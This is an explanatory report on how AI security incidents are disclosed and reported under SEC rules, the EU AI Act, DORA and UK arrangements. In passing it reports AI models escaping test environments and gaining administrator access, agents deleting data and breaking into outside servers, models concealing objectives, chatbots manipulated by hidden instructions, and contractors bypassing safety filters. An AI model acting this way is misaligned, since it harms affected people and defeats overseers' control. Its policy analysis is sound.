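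Relying on goodwill is a weakness because a company can stop cooperating when it has most to hide. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that goodwill does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Its list of gaps also includes the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment and weak protection for whistleblowers.

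AISI also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, because it will want access to their next models. Outsiders can judge only what AISI publishes, and there is no sign that this incentive has softened its published work. Its August account of the incident named both developers' models, and its December report described how well OpenAI's models could hack with their safeguards off.

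Opponents of compulsory powers warn that Britain could lose access to the best models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. These figures support the argument only modestly. Britain had no AI law when companies held back that 7 percent, so other causes must explain it, and the EU's figure is only four percentage points higher.

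A sensible compromise would be to keep voluntary testing as the normal route but legally require developers to report serious incidents and to give AISI access unless they have a good reason to refuse. The law would mainly affect developers that stopped cooperating, although one based abroad could still respond by withdrawing its model from Britain.

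## When must an AI security problem be disclosed under SEC rules?

A US company with publicly traded securities must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors. That decision may come after the day the company discovers the problem. The company can usually keep an AI failure private if investors would not care about it, even if it is technically serious. Brokers, investment advisers and stock exchanges also have to warn their customers or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about certain incidents. These rules are meant to protect investors, customers and markets rather than to make AI safe, and none of them is specific to AI.

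| Rule | Who must act | What triggers it | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | US listed companies | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after finding it material | The public |
| Form 6-K | Foreign listed companies | A material incident the company discloses, or must disclose, elsewhere | Promptly | The public |
| Regulation S-K, Item 106 (Form 20-F, Item 16K, for foreign companies) | Listed companies | None; it applies every year | With the annual report | The public |
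| Risk factors | Listed companies and companies going public | Anything that makes the investment risky | In the prospectus and annual report | The public |
| Regulation S-P | Brokers, funds, investment advisers and some others | Unauthorised access to or use of sensitive customer information | 30 days after becoming aware | The affected customers |
| Regulation SCI | Exchanges, clearing agencies and some trading systems | A disruption, intrusion or compliance failure in key systems | Immediately, then in writing within 24 hours | The SEC, in confidence |

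### How the four-day deadline works

US companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. Under Item 1.05, which the SEC adopted in July 2023, a company must describe the nature, scope and timing of a cybersecurity incident and its actual or likely impact on the business, as *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update* explains. A company that does not yet know the impact must still file, state what information is missing, and add it within four business days of learning it.

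Item 1.05 requires a company to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. This is meant to stop companies from putting off the decision, as a bank can put off classifying an incident under DORA. The SEC's explanation of the rule gives an example of unreasonable delay: a board committee deliberately postponing its meeting. An honest investigation can still take weeks, and the rule sets no maximum time for the decision.

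The US Attorney General can delay a disclosure by telling the SEC in writing that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more days and, in extraordinary national-security cases, by a final 60, for a total of up to 120 days. The company requests the delay through the FBI, but the filing deadline still applies while the request is pending. The Justice Department delayed a disclosure this way in 2024, after hackers copied the call and text records of nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers. AT&T learned of the theft in April and disclosed it in July.

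Foreign companies have parallel duties under Forms 20-F and 6-K, according to the *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) from SIFMA and other US financial trade associations. Form 6-K has no four-day deadline, but a foreign company must promptly report to the US market what it publishes, or has to publish, at home. The German bank in the earlier examples would therefore first check EU market-abuse law, which requires it to publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible, and would then file the same information in the United States.

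### Annual reports and risk factors

Regulation S-K is the SEC's main list of what companies must put in their filings. Item 106 requires a listed company to describe each year how it assesses and manages material cybersecurity risks, including risks from suppliers. The company must also explain what its managers and board do about these risks, and whether any of them has materially affected the business or is likely to. It does not have to list its known weaknesses. If it has given AI agents access to its source code and that access is a material risk, a description that covered only passwords and firewalls would be incomplete.

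A company must also describe the main factors that make its shares risky. Warning that something "could" happen can mislead investors if it already has. In October 2024, Unisys, an IT company, paid $4 million to settle SEC charges that it had described its cybersecurity risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. Similarly, if a fraudster used a company's AI assistant to copy thousands of customer records, and a month later the company warned only that attackers "might" manipulate the assistant, that warning could expose the company to legal action if the leak was important to the business. This is true even if the company never had to file a Form 8-K.

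### Extra duties for financial firms

Regulation S-P requires brokers, funds, investment advisers and transfer agents (firms that keep shareholder records) to notify customers if an unauthorised person has accessed or used their sensitive information, or probably has. Firms can skip the notice if they investigate and find that substantial harm or inconvenience is unlikely. They must also make sure that their suppliers tell them about a breach within 72 hours, whereas DORA leaves that deadline to the contract. The SEC introduced these duties in its 2024 amendments, with compliance dates of 3 December 2025 for larger firms and 3 June 2026 for smaller ones.

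Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) is much closer to European incident reporting. A stock exchange must notify the SEC as soon as responsible staff have good reason to think that an important system has failed or been broken into. It does not have to decide first whether the event is material, though it can leave events with little or no impact for a quarterly report. If an exchange's AI tool for monitoring trades crashed the trading system for an hour, the exchange would have to notify the SEC that day.

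In 2022 and 2023 the SEC proposed extending this kind of reporting by requiring investment advisers and brokers to notify it of significant cyber incidents, and by applying Regulation SCI to more firms. It also proposed rules on conflicts of interest that arise when firms use predictive technology, including AI, to influence customers. The SEC withdrew all of these proposals in June 2025. An investment adviser whose AI system fails badly therefore usually has no duty to send the SEC a confidential incident report, though it may have to tell its customers and, if it is listed, its investors.

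### What makes a problem material

The test comes from two Supreme Court decisions. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact meets the test if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, or that it would significantly alter the total mix of information available. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) added that, for an event that may or may not happen, the result depends on the event's probability and size.

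No fixed percentage of loss makes an incident material. Accountants often start with 5 percent of profit, but the SEC's staff have long warned against relying on any single number. For cyber incidents, the SEC also wants companies to consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitive position, and the chance of lawsuits or investigations. A small leak can therefore be material to a company that sells security software, because customers pay it to prevent leaks.

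An AI agent's failed attempt to escape from a test, for example, may be immaterial because it has no financial effect, but an embarrassing chatbot error may be material if it makes a company lose its largest customer, even though researchers learn nothing about AI from it.

### A developer loses its model weights

In the earlier example, an American developer concluded on Tuesday 12 January 2027 that someone had probably stolen the weights of its model. Suppose the developer's shares trade on Nasdaq, its annual revenue is $20 billion, and the stolen model is its best. The managers estimate a one-in-five chance that copies of the model will cost the company $5 billion in sales. The expected loss is $1 billion, or 5 percent of annual revenue, before counting lawsuits or the loss of customers' trust. The managers decide on Thursday 14 January that the theft is material.

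The Form 8-K is due on Thursday 21 January, because the weekend and the public holiday on Monday 18 January don't count. If the managers had decided on the 12th, it would have been due on the 19th. The developer's confidential report to the AI Office is due on Sunday 17 January under the Code of Practice, so European officials would probably hear about the problem before American investors do.

The Form 8-K can be short. Item 1.05 does not require technical details that would hinder the developer's response, so the developer can leave out how the thief got past its login system. The developer still has to describe the likely damage to the business, and calling the stolen file "certain proprietary data" would hide the most important fact from investors.

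The answer would be different if the developer was about to retire the stolen model and it was no better than models anyone can download. Investors would have little reason to care about the theft, unless it showed that the newer models were equally exposed.

### A chatbot leaks customer data

Suppose a listed US brokerage has 2 million customers and $2 billion in annual revenue. On Monday 8 March 2027, it finds that a fraudster got its chatbot to give him the names, account numbers and recent trades of 6,000 customers by uploading a document with hidden instructions. The brokerage expects to spend $3 million on investigators, lawyers and compensation.

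The leak is a cybersecurity incident because nobody had authorised the fraudster to receive the records. It is probably not material, since it cost 0.15 percent of revenue and affects 0.3 percent of customers, so the brokerage does not have to file under Item 1.05. It must still notify the 6,000 customers under Regulation S-P by Wednesday 7 April, unless it can show that substantial harm is unlikely, which would be difficult with records this detailed.

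The decision could change as the investigation continues. Item 1.05 covers a series of related incidents as well as single ones, so the brokerage has to consider any other leaks through the same flaw together with this one. It also has to consider how important the chatbot is to its business. If it has told investors that automated advice will provide most of its growth, and must now switch the chatbot off for six months, the lost sales may matter much more than the $3 million.

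### An agent damages another company

The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers an unauthorised event on or through the company's information systems that endangers *the company's own* systems or the information in them. It therefore leaves out cases where an AI agent harms only other parties' systems.

Suppose a listed software company uses an agent to maintain a client's network. The agent finds a password for a logistics company's systems, logs in and deletes the delivery schedules, which costs the logistics company $40 million. The software company probably has no duty to file under Item 1.05, however large the damage, because the agent's actions passed through its systems without endangering them. The logistics company may have to file if it is listed, because the agent attacked its systems.

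The software company will often have to tell investors in another way. If it expects to pay a large claim, accounting rules may require it to record or describe the likely loss in its next financial statements. It may also have to disclose a major lawsuit or revise its risk factors. But none of these duties has a four-day deadline, so investors might wait weeks for news they would want right away. The company can announce the incident sooner under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, which is optional and covers other events.

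OpenAI's agents turned one of the company's internal programs into a message board before they broke into Hugging Face's servers in the summer. For a listed developer in the same position, the much more harmful break-in might not have counted as a cybersecurity incident under the SEC rules, because the servers belonged to another company. The message board might have counted, because it affected the developer's own systems, but the developer would still have had to decide whether it was material.

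### AI failures without an intruder

The SEC's definition refers to an unauthorised "occurrence", which is broader than unauthorised access. When it adopted the rule, the SEC explained that an accident can qualify even without any sign of malice, and gave the example of a company that accidentally exposes customer data to outsiders. An AI failure can therefore qualify without an attacker if nobody authorised what happened and it endangered the company's data or systems.

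| What the AI system did | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|
| Published private customer records by mistake | Yes |
| Used its normal permissions to delete a database that nobody wanted deleted | Probably |
| Stopped working after staff installed a faulty update | Disputed |
| Gave customers poor financial advice while running normally | No |

The deleted database is the most typical problem with agents. A company could argue that it authorised the deletion by giving the agent permission to delete files. But permission to use a tool doesn't cover every possible use of it, just as giving an employee a key to the warehouse doesn't authorise them to burn it down. The company's argument would be stronger if the agent had followed a badly written instruction from the company to clear out old files.

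The faulty update is harder to classify because staff meant to install it and nobody wanted the outage. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. CrowdStrike told investors promptly, but it used Item 8.01 and stressed that the event was not a cyberattack. Other companies could reasonably do the same after an ordinary AI outage. A firm that is unsure whether an outage was a cybersecurity incident should not choose Item 8.01 just to avoid deciding, because it may later find that data was exposed too.

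### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a share sale that raised $81 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files before first selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

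Several of these are security risks from the company's own models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a warning about Anthropic's reliance on its Claude models to write code and do safety research. A misaligned model could introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems or into the training of later models. Anthropic adds in the filing that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. It also warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is useful to investors, who would otherwise assume that insurance limits the company's losses.

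The filing includes past events as well as possible ones. It states that safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", a passage that ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes. The words "have been" are important after the Unisys case. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) describes two more specific disclosures:

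- Anthropic delayed the main training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against the theft of model weights. It warned that such delays could postpone revenue and weaken its competitive position.
- Four models entered outside computer systems during security tests because a wrongly configured test environment was connected to the internet. The unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model found a stored password, gained administrator privileges, changed settings and looked at a person's private data.

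Anthropic had already announced break-ins at three companies in July, but such facts have more legal weight in a prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material error or omission in a registration statement without proving that the company intended to deceive them. The company therefore has a strong reason to mention every serious danger, but much less reason to say which ones concern it most.

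Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down the danger because it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary business problem. This criticism can hold despite the headlines about 93 pages of warnings, because an investor who reads about human extinction and the usual commercial risks in the same flat tone may not learn how likely either is. The SEC has not checked the contents either, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed upon the prospectus's "accuracy or adequacy".

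Since its listing, Anthropic has also had to consider Form 8-K, and an incident from earlier in the year shows what that might involve. In April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum were using the company's new Mythos model. According to Anthropic's account of what seems to be the same case, in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at outside data companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to the models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to a version of Mythos that did not block dangerous questions about biology. Anthropic said it contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

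If this happened today, it would be a cybersecurity incident, because outsiders used the company's systems without permission. But nobody took the weights or reached customer data, so Anthropic could plausibly decide that it was immaterial to shareholders, even though it might matter much more to a biosecurity official.

Item 1.05 also does not cover every security decision that affects investors. On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic said it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident had caused the delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the delay could grow if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January. Investors would probably care about a late product, but Item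 1.05 does not require a company to report a delay when there has been no incident.

### What the SEC's cyber unit investigates

The SEC's Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit has about 30 staff and replaced a unit with about 50, according to Goodwin's *SEC Announces Creation of Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit* (2025). The older unit began in 2017 as the Cyber Unit and grew in 2022, when the SEC made cryptocurrency a larger part of its work, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup February 2025* (2025).

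The SEC (2025) gave the new unit seven priorities. Most involve fraud or theft, such as using AI to deceive investors, hacking companies for inside information, and taking over customers' brokerage accounts. The two relevant here are regulated firms' compliance with cybersecurity rules and fraudulent disclosure about cybersecurity by listed companies. The word "fraudulent" suggests that the unit is less interested in companies that make honest mistakes about materiality. In *Rebranding of SEC Cyber Unit Reflects Shift in Enforcement Priorities*, King & Spalding also expects the unit to focus on fraud and clear-cut misconduct, especially where it hurts ordinary investors.

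Early cases fit that description. In April 2025, the SEC accused Ramil Palafox, the founder of PGI Global, of a $198 million investment fraud, and the unit's chief, Laura D'Allaird, highlighted the fake AI trading platform he had advertised. That December, the SEC sued several supposed crypto platforms and investment clubs that had allegedly taken at least $14 million, partly by offering tips that they said came from AI. Neither case involved a listed company that had concealed a security failure in a real AI system.

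### SolarWinds and the limits of enforcement

The SEC's most ambitious cybersecurity disclosure case failed. SolarWinds sold software that companies and government agencies used to manage their networks. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to the software, and about 18,000 customers installed them. SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's defences before the attack and about the attack's extent afterwards.

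In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds. The SEC had argued that weak passwords and access controls breached a law on internal accounting controls, but the judge held that this law covers financial accounting, not cybersecurity in general. He also rejected the claim that the company's first announcement of the attack was misleading, because SolarWinds had written it within days, early in its investigation, and had made clear that the problem was serious. He let the SEC continue only with fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website, which described password and access practices that the company allegedly did not follow. The SEC dropped those claims in November 2025.

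The case did not test Item 1.05, which did not exist in 2020, and the SEC said its decision to drop the case did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Even so, the case suggests that a court is unlikely to punish an AI company for an honest early announcement that turns out to be incomplete. General warnings and vague praise of the company's own security are also hard to challenge. Specific claims are riskier. A developer that says it encrypts every copy of its model weights, when employees know it does not, is in a similar position to SolarWinds with the security claims on its website.

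This could lead a cautious lawyer to recommend that AI developers write less about how they protect their models, because vague statements rarely lead to fraud charges. That would be unfortunate, because outsiders rely on the unusually detailed accounts that developers publish now. It would be better for engineers to check each claim before the company publishes it.

The SEC has had more success with false claims about what AI products can do, often called "AI washing". In January 2025, it settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice technology for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that its product made human order-takers unnecessary, but people had to help with the great majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances. Three months later, it accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more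 than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the SEC, contractors did the work by hand.

These cases are easier to prove than the SolarWinds case because an order is taken by either a machine or a person, whereas "strong security" is a matter of degree. The same method could work for some security claims, such as a statement that no model has ever entered an outside system during testing.

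### Does early disclosure help attackers?

Early disclosure protects people who would otherwise buy shares without knowing about the damage, and gives insiders less time to profit. Equifax, a credit bureau, found in July 2017 that hackers had broken into its systems, and told the public in September. Jun Ying, a senior technology manager there, worked out what had happened and sold his shares in August. He avoided a loss of more than $117,000 and went to prison for four months.

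Critics say four days is too soon. Banking and securities associations have petitioned the SEC to remove Item 1.05 and its Form 6-K counterpart, and the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* collects responses. According to LexBlog's summary, trade associations argue in their 2026 letter that companies now disclose prematurely, give investors less useful information, and face class actions over incomplete early statements. They say investors would still be protected, because companies would have to disclose material risks under older rules and could not give important news to selected investors first.

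Attackers have tried to use the threat of SEC attention to press victims to pay. In November 2023, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that its victim, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the gang's attack within four days, although Item 1.05 was not yet in force.

The objection is more convincing for some AI problems than for ordinary breaches. A company can often close a stolen account in an hour, but it may need weeks to stop an AI assistant from following hidden instructions, and even a brief public notice could lead other criminals to try the same trick. To reduce this danger, the company can restrict what the assistant can reach before filing and leave the details of the attack out of the notice. The Attorney General can allow a delay only if the danger extends to national security or public safety.

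On the whole, the case for disclosure is stronger. Item 1.05 covers only material incidents, does not require the technical details attackers need most, and allows time for a reasonable investigation before the four days begin. Allowing a short delay for companies that can show that disclosure would expose an unfixed flaw would be better than removing the rule, which would leave the timing largely to companies that have just suffered an embarrassing failure.

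### What the SEC might change

The SEC now wants companies to disclose less. Its leaders have called for the "minimum effective dose" of regulation, based on financial materiality, according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* (2026) reports that the SEC announced a broad reform of Regulation S-K in January 2026 to avoid "an avalanche of immaterial information". The SEC took comments until 13 April, according to JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying Item 106.

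Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) shows that the SEC planned to publish a general disclosure proposal in October, though Haughey (2026), in *A Summary of the SEC’s Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals*, cautioned that this was not guaranteed. The proposal the SEC issued on 13 November dealt with executive pay, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). In early December, Items 1.05 and 106 still appeared to be in force and unamended.

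In May, the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, as Paul, Weiss' *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Option* (2026) explains. This could also affect AI disclosures, because companies use their quarterly reports to update risk factors that have changed materially. If an AI developer discovered in February that its models could evade its monitoring, and no incident had occurred, investors might have to wait until summer rather than spring for the update.

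If the SEC will not remove Item 1.05, the trade associations want it to adopt a definition of an incident closer to the one US banking regulators use. The banking definition requires actual harm to a computer system or its data, while the SEC's also covers events that only endanger them. A company that caught a thief halfway through copying its model weights might then have nothing to report. But the banking definition does not require the event to be unauthorised, so an agent that wiped a database with its normal permissions would clearly count.

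## How can a risk be raised before anything has happened?

The right route depends mostly on who has noticed the risk. An employee of an AI developer can anonymously report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the AI Office, and anyone who expects a company to mislead investors can send the SEC a tip. A company can answer consultations, put formal questions to regulators or, in finance, talk to its own supervisor. Someone who has found a specific flaw in a product should tell the product's maker before contacting any of these bodies. Most routes are for reporting a broken rule or suggesting changes to the rules, so a risk that breaks no rule is hard to raise formally.

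### Software flaws go to the vendor first

Security researchers practise coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the vendor privately, allows time for a fix (often 90 days) and then publishes. The report stays private at first because usually only the vendor can repair the flaw, and anyone else who knows about it could leak it. The time limit stops the vendor from ignoring the report indefinitely.

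If the vendor does not answer, or the flaw affects several companies' products, the finder can go to a national cyber response team. The EU's NIS2 directive requires each member state to appoint one such team as a coordinator. The coordinator helps finders contact vendors, negotiates a timetable for publication and accepts anonymous reports. Financial and AI regulators are a poor first choice because they cannot write the fix and would have to contact the vendor themselves.

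With AI, it can be unclear who the vendor is. In an earlier example, a payment firm's tests showed that its AI assistant followed instructions hidden in invoices. The firm should tell both the software company that built the assistant and the developer of the underlying model, since either may be able to reduce the danger. There may never be a complete fix, because the weakness lies in how the model reads documents, so it would be reasonable to publish the finding once the companies have restricted what their assistants can reach. Meanwhile, the firm can send its supervisor a voluntary threat notice under DORA.

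### Routes into the AI Office

| Route | Who may use it | What it is for | Confidentiality | What the Office does in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service desk | Anyone affected by the Act | Questions about the rules | Common questions may appear in a public FAQ | Answers, with no legal deadline |
| Consultations | Usually anyone | Comments on a draft | Responses may become public | Considers responses, but need not answer each one |
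| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Suspected breaches involving AI systems that the Office supervises | Confidential, but not anonymous | Says if the complaint is outside its remit |
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build on another company's model | Suspected breaches by the model's provider | Not anonymous; the provider may see the file | Examines the complaint and says if it is ineligible |
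| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a company the Office supervises | Suspected breaches | Anonymous if the person wishes | Acknowledges, assesses and gives feedback |
| Advisory forum | Appointed members | Advice on applying the Act | Depends on the forum's rules | Considers the advice |
| Scientific panel | Appointed members | Formal alerts about models | Members must protect confidential information | May investigate |

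The whistleblower tool has the firmest response deadlines. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, reports that the Office acknowledges a report within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use the tool, so an outside evaluator under contract to a developer would probably qualify. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a secure inbox lets people answer the Office's follow-up questions without giving their names.

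Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from dismissal and other retaliation. They need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, but they can report a breach that hasn't happened yet if it is very likely to. For example, an engineer who learns that a company plans to release a model without the required tests can report this before the release. People who think a model is dangerous even though it fully complies with the Act are in a weaker position, because they have no breach to report.

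The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may not help an employee in San Francisco. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says US insiders may qualify for SEC protection and recommends talking to a lawyer before contacting the Office. Since January 2026, California has protected some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but its law does not mention foreign regulators.

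Independent researchers have the fewest options. They have no professional link to the developer, so they cannot use the whistleblower tool. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties, and the downstream channel is open only to companies that build on a model. A researcher who found evidence that a developer was neglecting its security duties would have to write to the Office informally. This gap is odd because independent researchers uncovered the RubyGems case.

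A downstream company can complain about a model provider's cybersecurity. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the provider can read the file when defending itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data from the case for ten years after closing it. A small software company may therefore hesitate to accuse the supplier its product depends on.

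The scientific panel's "qualified alert" comes closest to a way of reporting a danger before it causes harm. The panel can issue one without an incident or breach if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class. According to the text of Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu, the alert must give the provider's point of contact, the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing the board of member states' representatives, the Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it does not have to do either. Outsiders cannot issue alerts, though they can send evidence to a panel member, who may ignore it.

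The advisory forum has members from industry, civil society and academia, and gives broader advice. At its meeting on 16 November, it discussed AI agents as a possible subject for future work, according to Uuk. A company outside the forum could offer evidence to a member from its sector.

The service desk is enough for a simple question of interpretation. According to the European Commission's FAQ, for example, the Act covers AI agents even though it does not define them. Some dates in the FAQ have not been updated since the July amendments, so companies should check them against the current law.

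Someone who wants different reporting duties for model providers could propose a change to the Code of Practice, for instance to make escapes from test environments reportable even when they cause no harm. The Act directs the Office to encourage revisions of the Code "as appropriate" but sets no date. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the original drafting, including companies, academics and civil society groups.

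### EBA and ESMA

Anyone can respond when EBA or ESMA consults on a draft technical standard. Consultations typically last about three months. The authorities publish responses unless the respondent asks them not to. They also publish a final report that summarises the comments and explains what they changed. After consulting on DORA's incident reports, for example, the European Supervisory Authorities gave firms longer to submit the intermediate report and shortened the template.

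The question-and-answer process is for questions about existing rules. The Dublin payment firm could ask whether a fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice has gained "unauthorised access" under DORA, which was the hardest point in its classification. Anyone may submit a question, though a financial firm should first consider asking its own supervisor. The authorities publish the answers, which are not legally binding and can take many months. They pass questions about interpreting EU law to the European Commission.

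EBA and ESMA each have a stakeholder group of 30 people from financial firms, consumer and employee organisations, small businesses and universities. The groups advise on draft rules and can raise problems on their own initiative. They can also ask their authority to investigate a national supervisor that may be breaking EU law. Outsiders have to persuade a member to take up their concern.

A firm's supervisor is usually the best contact for a concern about its systems. The conversation is confidential, and the supervisor can act on the concern, while EBA mostly cannot. Employees can also report suspected breaches by their firm through the supervisor's whistleblowing channel, and the supervisor normally has to give feedback within three months. EBA and ESMA have their own channels, but EBA's is mainly for breaches by supervisors, while ESMA's also covers the firms it supervises directly.

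### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI can discuss a danger with anyone, but it has no duty to reply or investigate. A researcher can write to it directly, apply for a grant when a funding round is open, or propose a joint project. A written research agreement can set out who may see the results and when. Without one, the sender should be aware that AISI is part of the government and must respond to freedom-of-information requests, although the law has exemptions for confidential and commercially sensitive material.

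Calls for evidence usually come from ministers or parliamentary committees, not from AISI. Committees publish most of the written evidence they accept but may agree to keep some of it confidential.

British law makes it easier for workers to claim protection if they report wrongdoing to a body on an official list. The list includes the data-protection and financial regulators, but the UK AI Security Institute does not appear to be on it. A worker who reported a risk directly to the institute would have to meet stricter conditions to be protected.

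### The SEC

Anyone can send the SEC a comment letter on a proposed rule. The SEC publishes the letters and must address the significant points in them when it adopts the final rule. Anyone can also petition for a new rule or the repeal of an old one, as the banking associations did with Item 1.05. The SEC publishes petitions too, but has no fixed deadline for deciding on them.

The SEC accepts tips about possible violations of securities law from anyone, including people outside the United States. It keeps tips confidential and rarely tells the sender what it has done with the information. A whistleblower whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. To stay anonymous and still claim an award, the person must use a lawyer. Federal protection against retaliation under the award programme requires a written report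 to the SEC, so complaining only to a manager is not enough.

A person can report a violation to the SEC when it is "about to occur". Suppose an engineer at a listed AI developer reads in a draft annual report that the company encrypts every copy of its model weights, and knows this is false. The engineer can tell the SEC before the company files the report. If the company makes no claim about encryption and its weak security is immaterial to investors, the SEC has little reason to act.

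SEC rules also prohibit companies, including unlisted ones, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the SEC. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI over agreements that they said had this effect.

### What one consultation achieved

Respondents to the European Commission's consultation on serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, which ran for six weeks until 7 November 2025, may learn little about the effect of their submissions. They had 500 characters to explain why they disagreed with an example and 1,500 to suggest others (European Commission, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*). *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025) is a longer version of an academic group's answers, published because the limits were so tight.

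AFME, an association of banks and other financial firms, made unusually specific requests in its *Consultation Response* (2025). The Commission could grant only some of them by changing the guidance.

| AFME's request | Could guidance grant it? |
|---|---|
| Give deployers more than 24 hours to alert the provider | Yes; the Act says "immediately", and the 24 hours are the Commission's interpretation |
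| Correct a sentence that treats credit-scoring systems as if they were financial firms | Yes |
| Let firms attach logs and model versions to the report securely | Yes, by changing the template |
| Forbid only changes that may "significantly" affect an investigation | Partly; guidance can give examples, but the Act does not contain that word |
| Drop reports on fundamental rights where data-protection law already requires one | No; the Act expressly keeps this duty |

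In some of the most important cases, reports on fundamental rights would not duplicate those under data-protection law, although AFME argued that they would. For example, a bank's loan-scoring tool can discriminate by postcode without anyone losing, altering or disclosing personal data, so there may be no data breach to report. AFME's request for more than 24 hours is also weaker than it looks, because a deployer only has to raise the alarm, while the provider prepares the report.

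The Commission promised a summary of the responses, but more than a year after the deadline, neither the summary nor the final guidance seems to have appeared. Respondents therefore cannot tell whether the Commission accepted any of their suggestions.

Two later changes matched what parts of industry wanted, but neither is good evidence that this consultation had an effect. The EU had broader reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission also proposed a single entry point for incident reports, which resembles the reporting hub that AFME mentioned. But it did so on 19 November 2025, only 12 days after the consultation closed, so it must already have been working on the idea.

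A respondent can still make a change more likely by proposing exact wording that the authority has the power to adopt. Someone who wants to change the law itself should write to members of the European Parliament and national governments.

### Consultations open or announced in December 2026

None of the five bodies appeared to have an open consultation specifically on AI security in early December. The closest opportunities were:

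- **Fundamental-rights assessments for high-risk AI:** The European Commission is taking comments on its draft template until 15 January 2027. Respondents could suggest a question about attackers who manipulate a system into discriminating.
- **The petition to remove Item 1.05:** The SEC has not set a closing date for comments.
- **Liability for insecure technology in the UK:** The government plans to consult in 2027 but has not announced dates.
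- **Detailed rules under the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill:** The government has promised a consultation, also without a closing date.

The Commission must also publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission has not announced a consultation on a draft, but a consultation would be a good opportunity to suggest how providers should look for attacks.

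### What to leave out of a public submission

Attackers can read published responses too. A submission should therefore leave out:

- prompts or code that would let a reader repeat an attack
- the name and version of any product with an unfixed flaw
- passwords, network plans and the settings that trigger security alarms
- personal data and the names of affected customers
- trade secrets and, for a listed company, important news that it has not yet told investors

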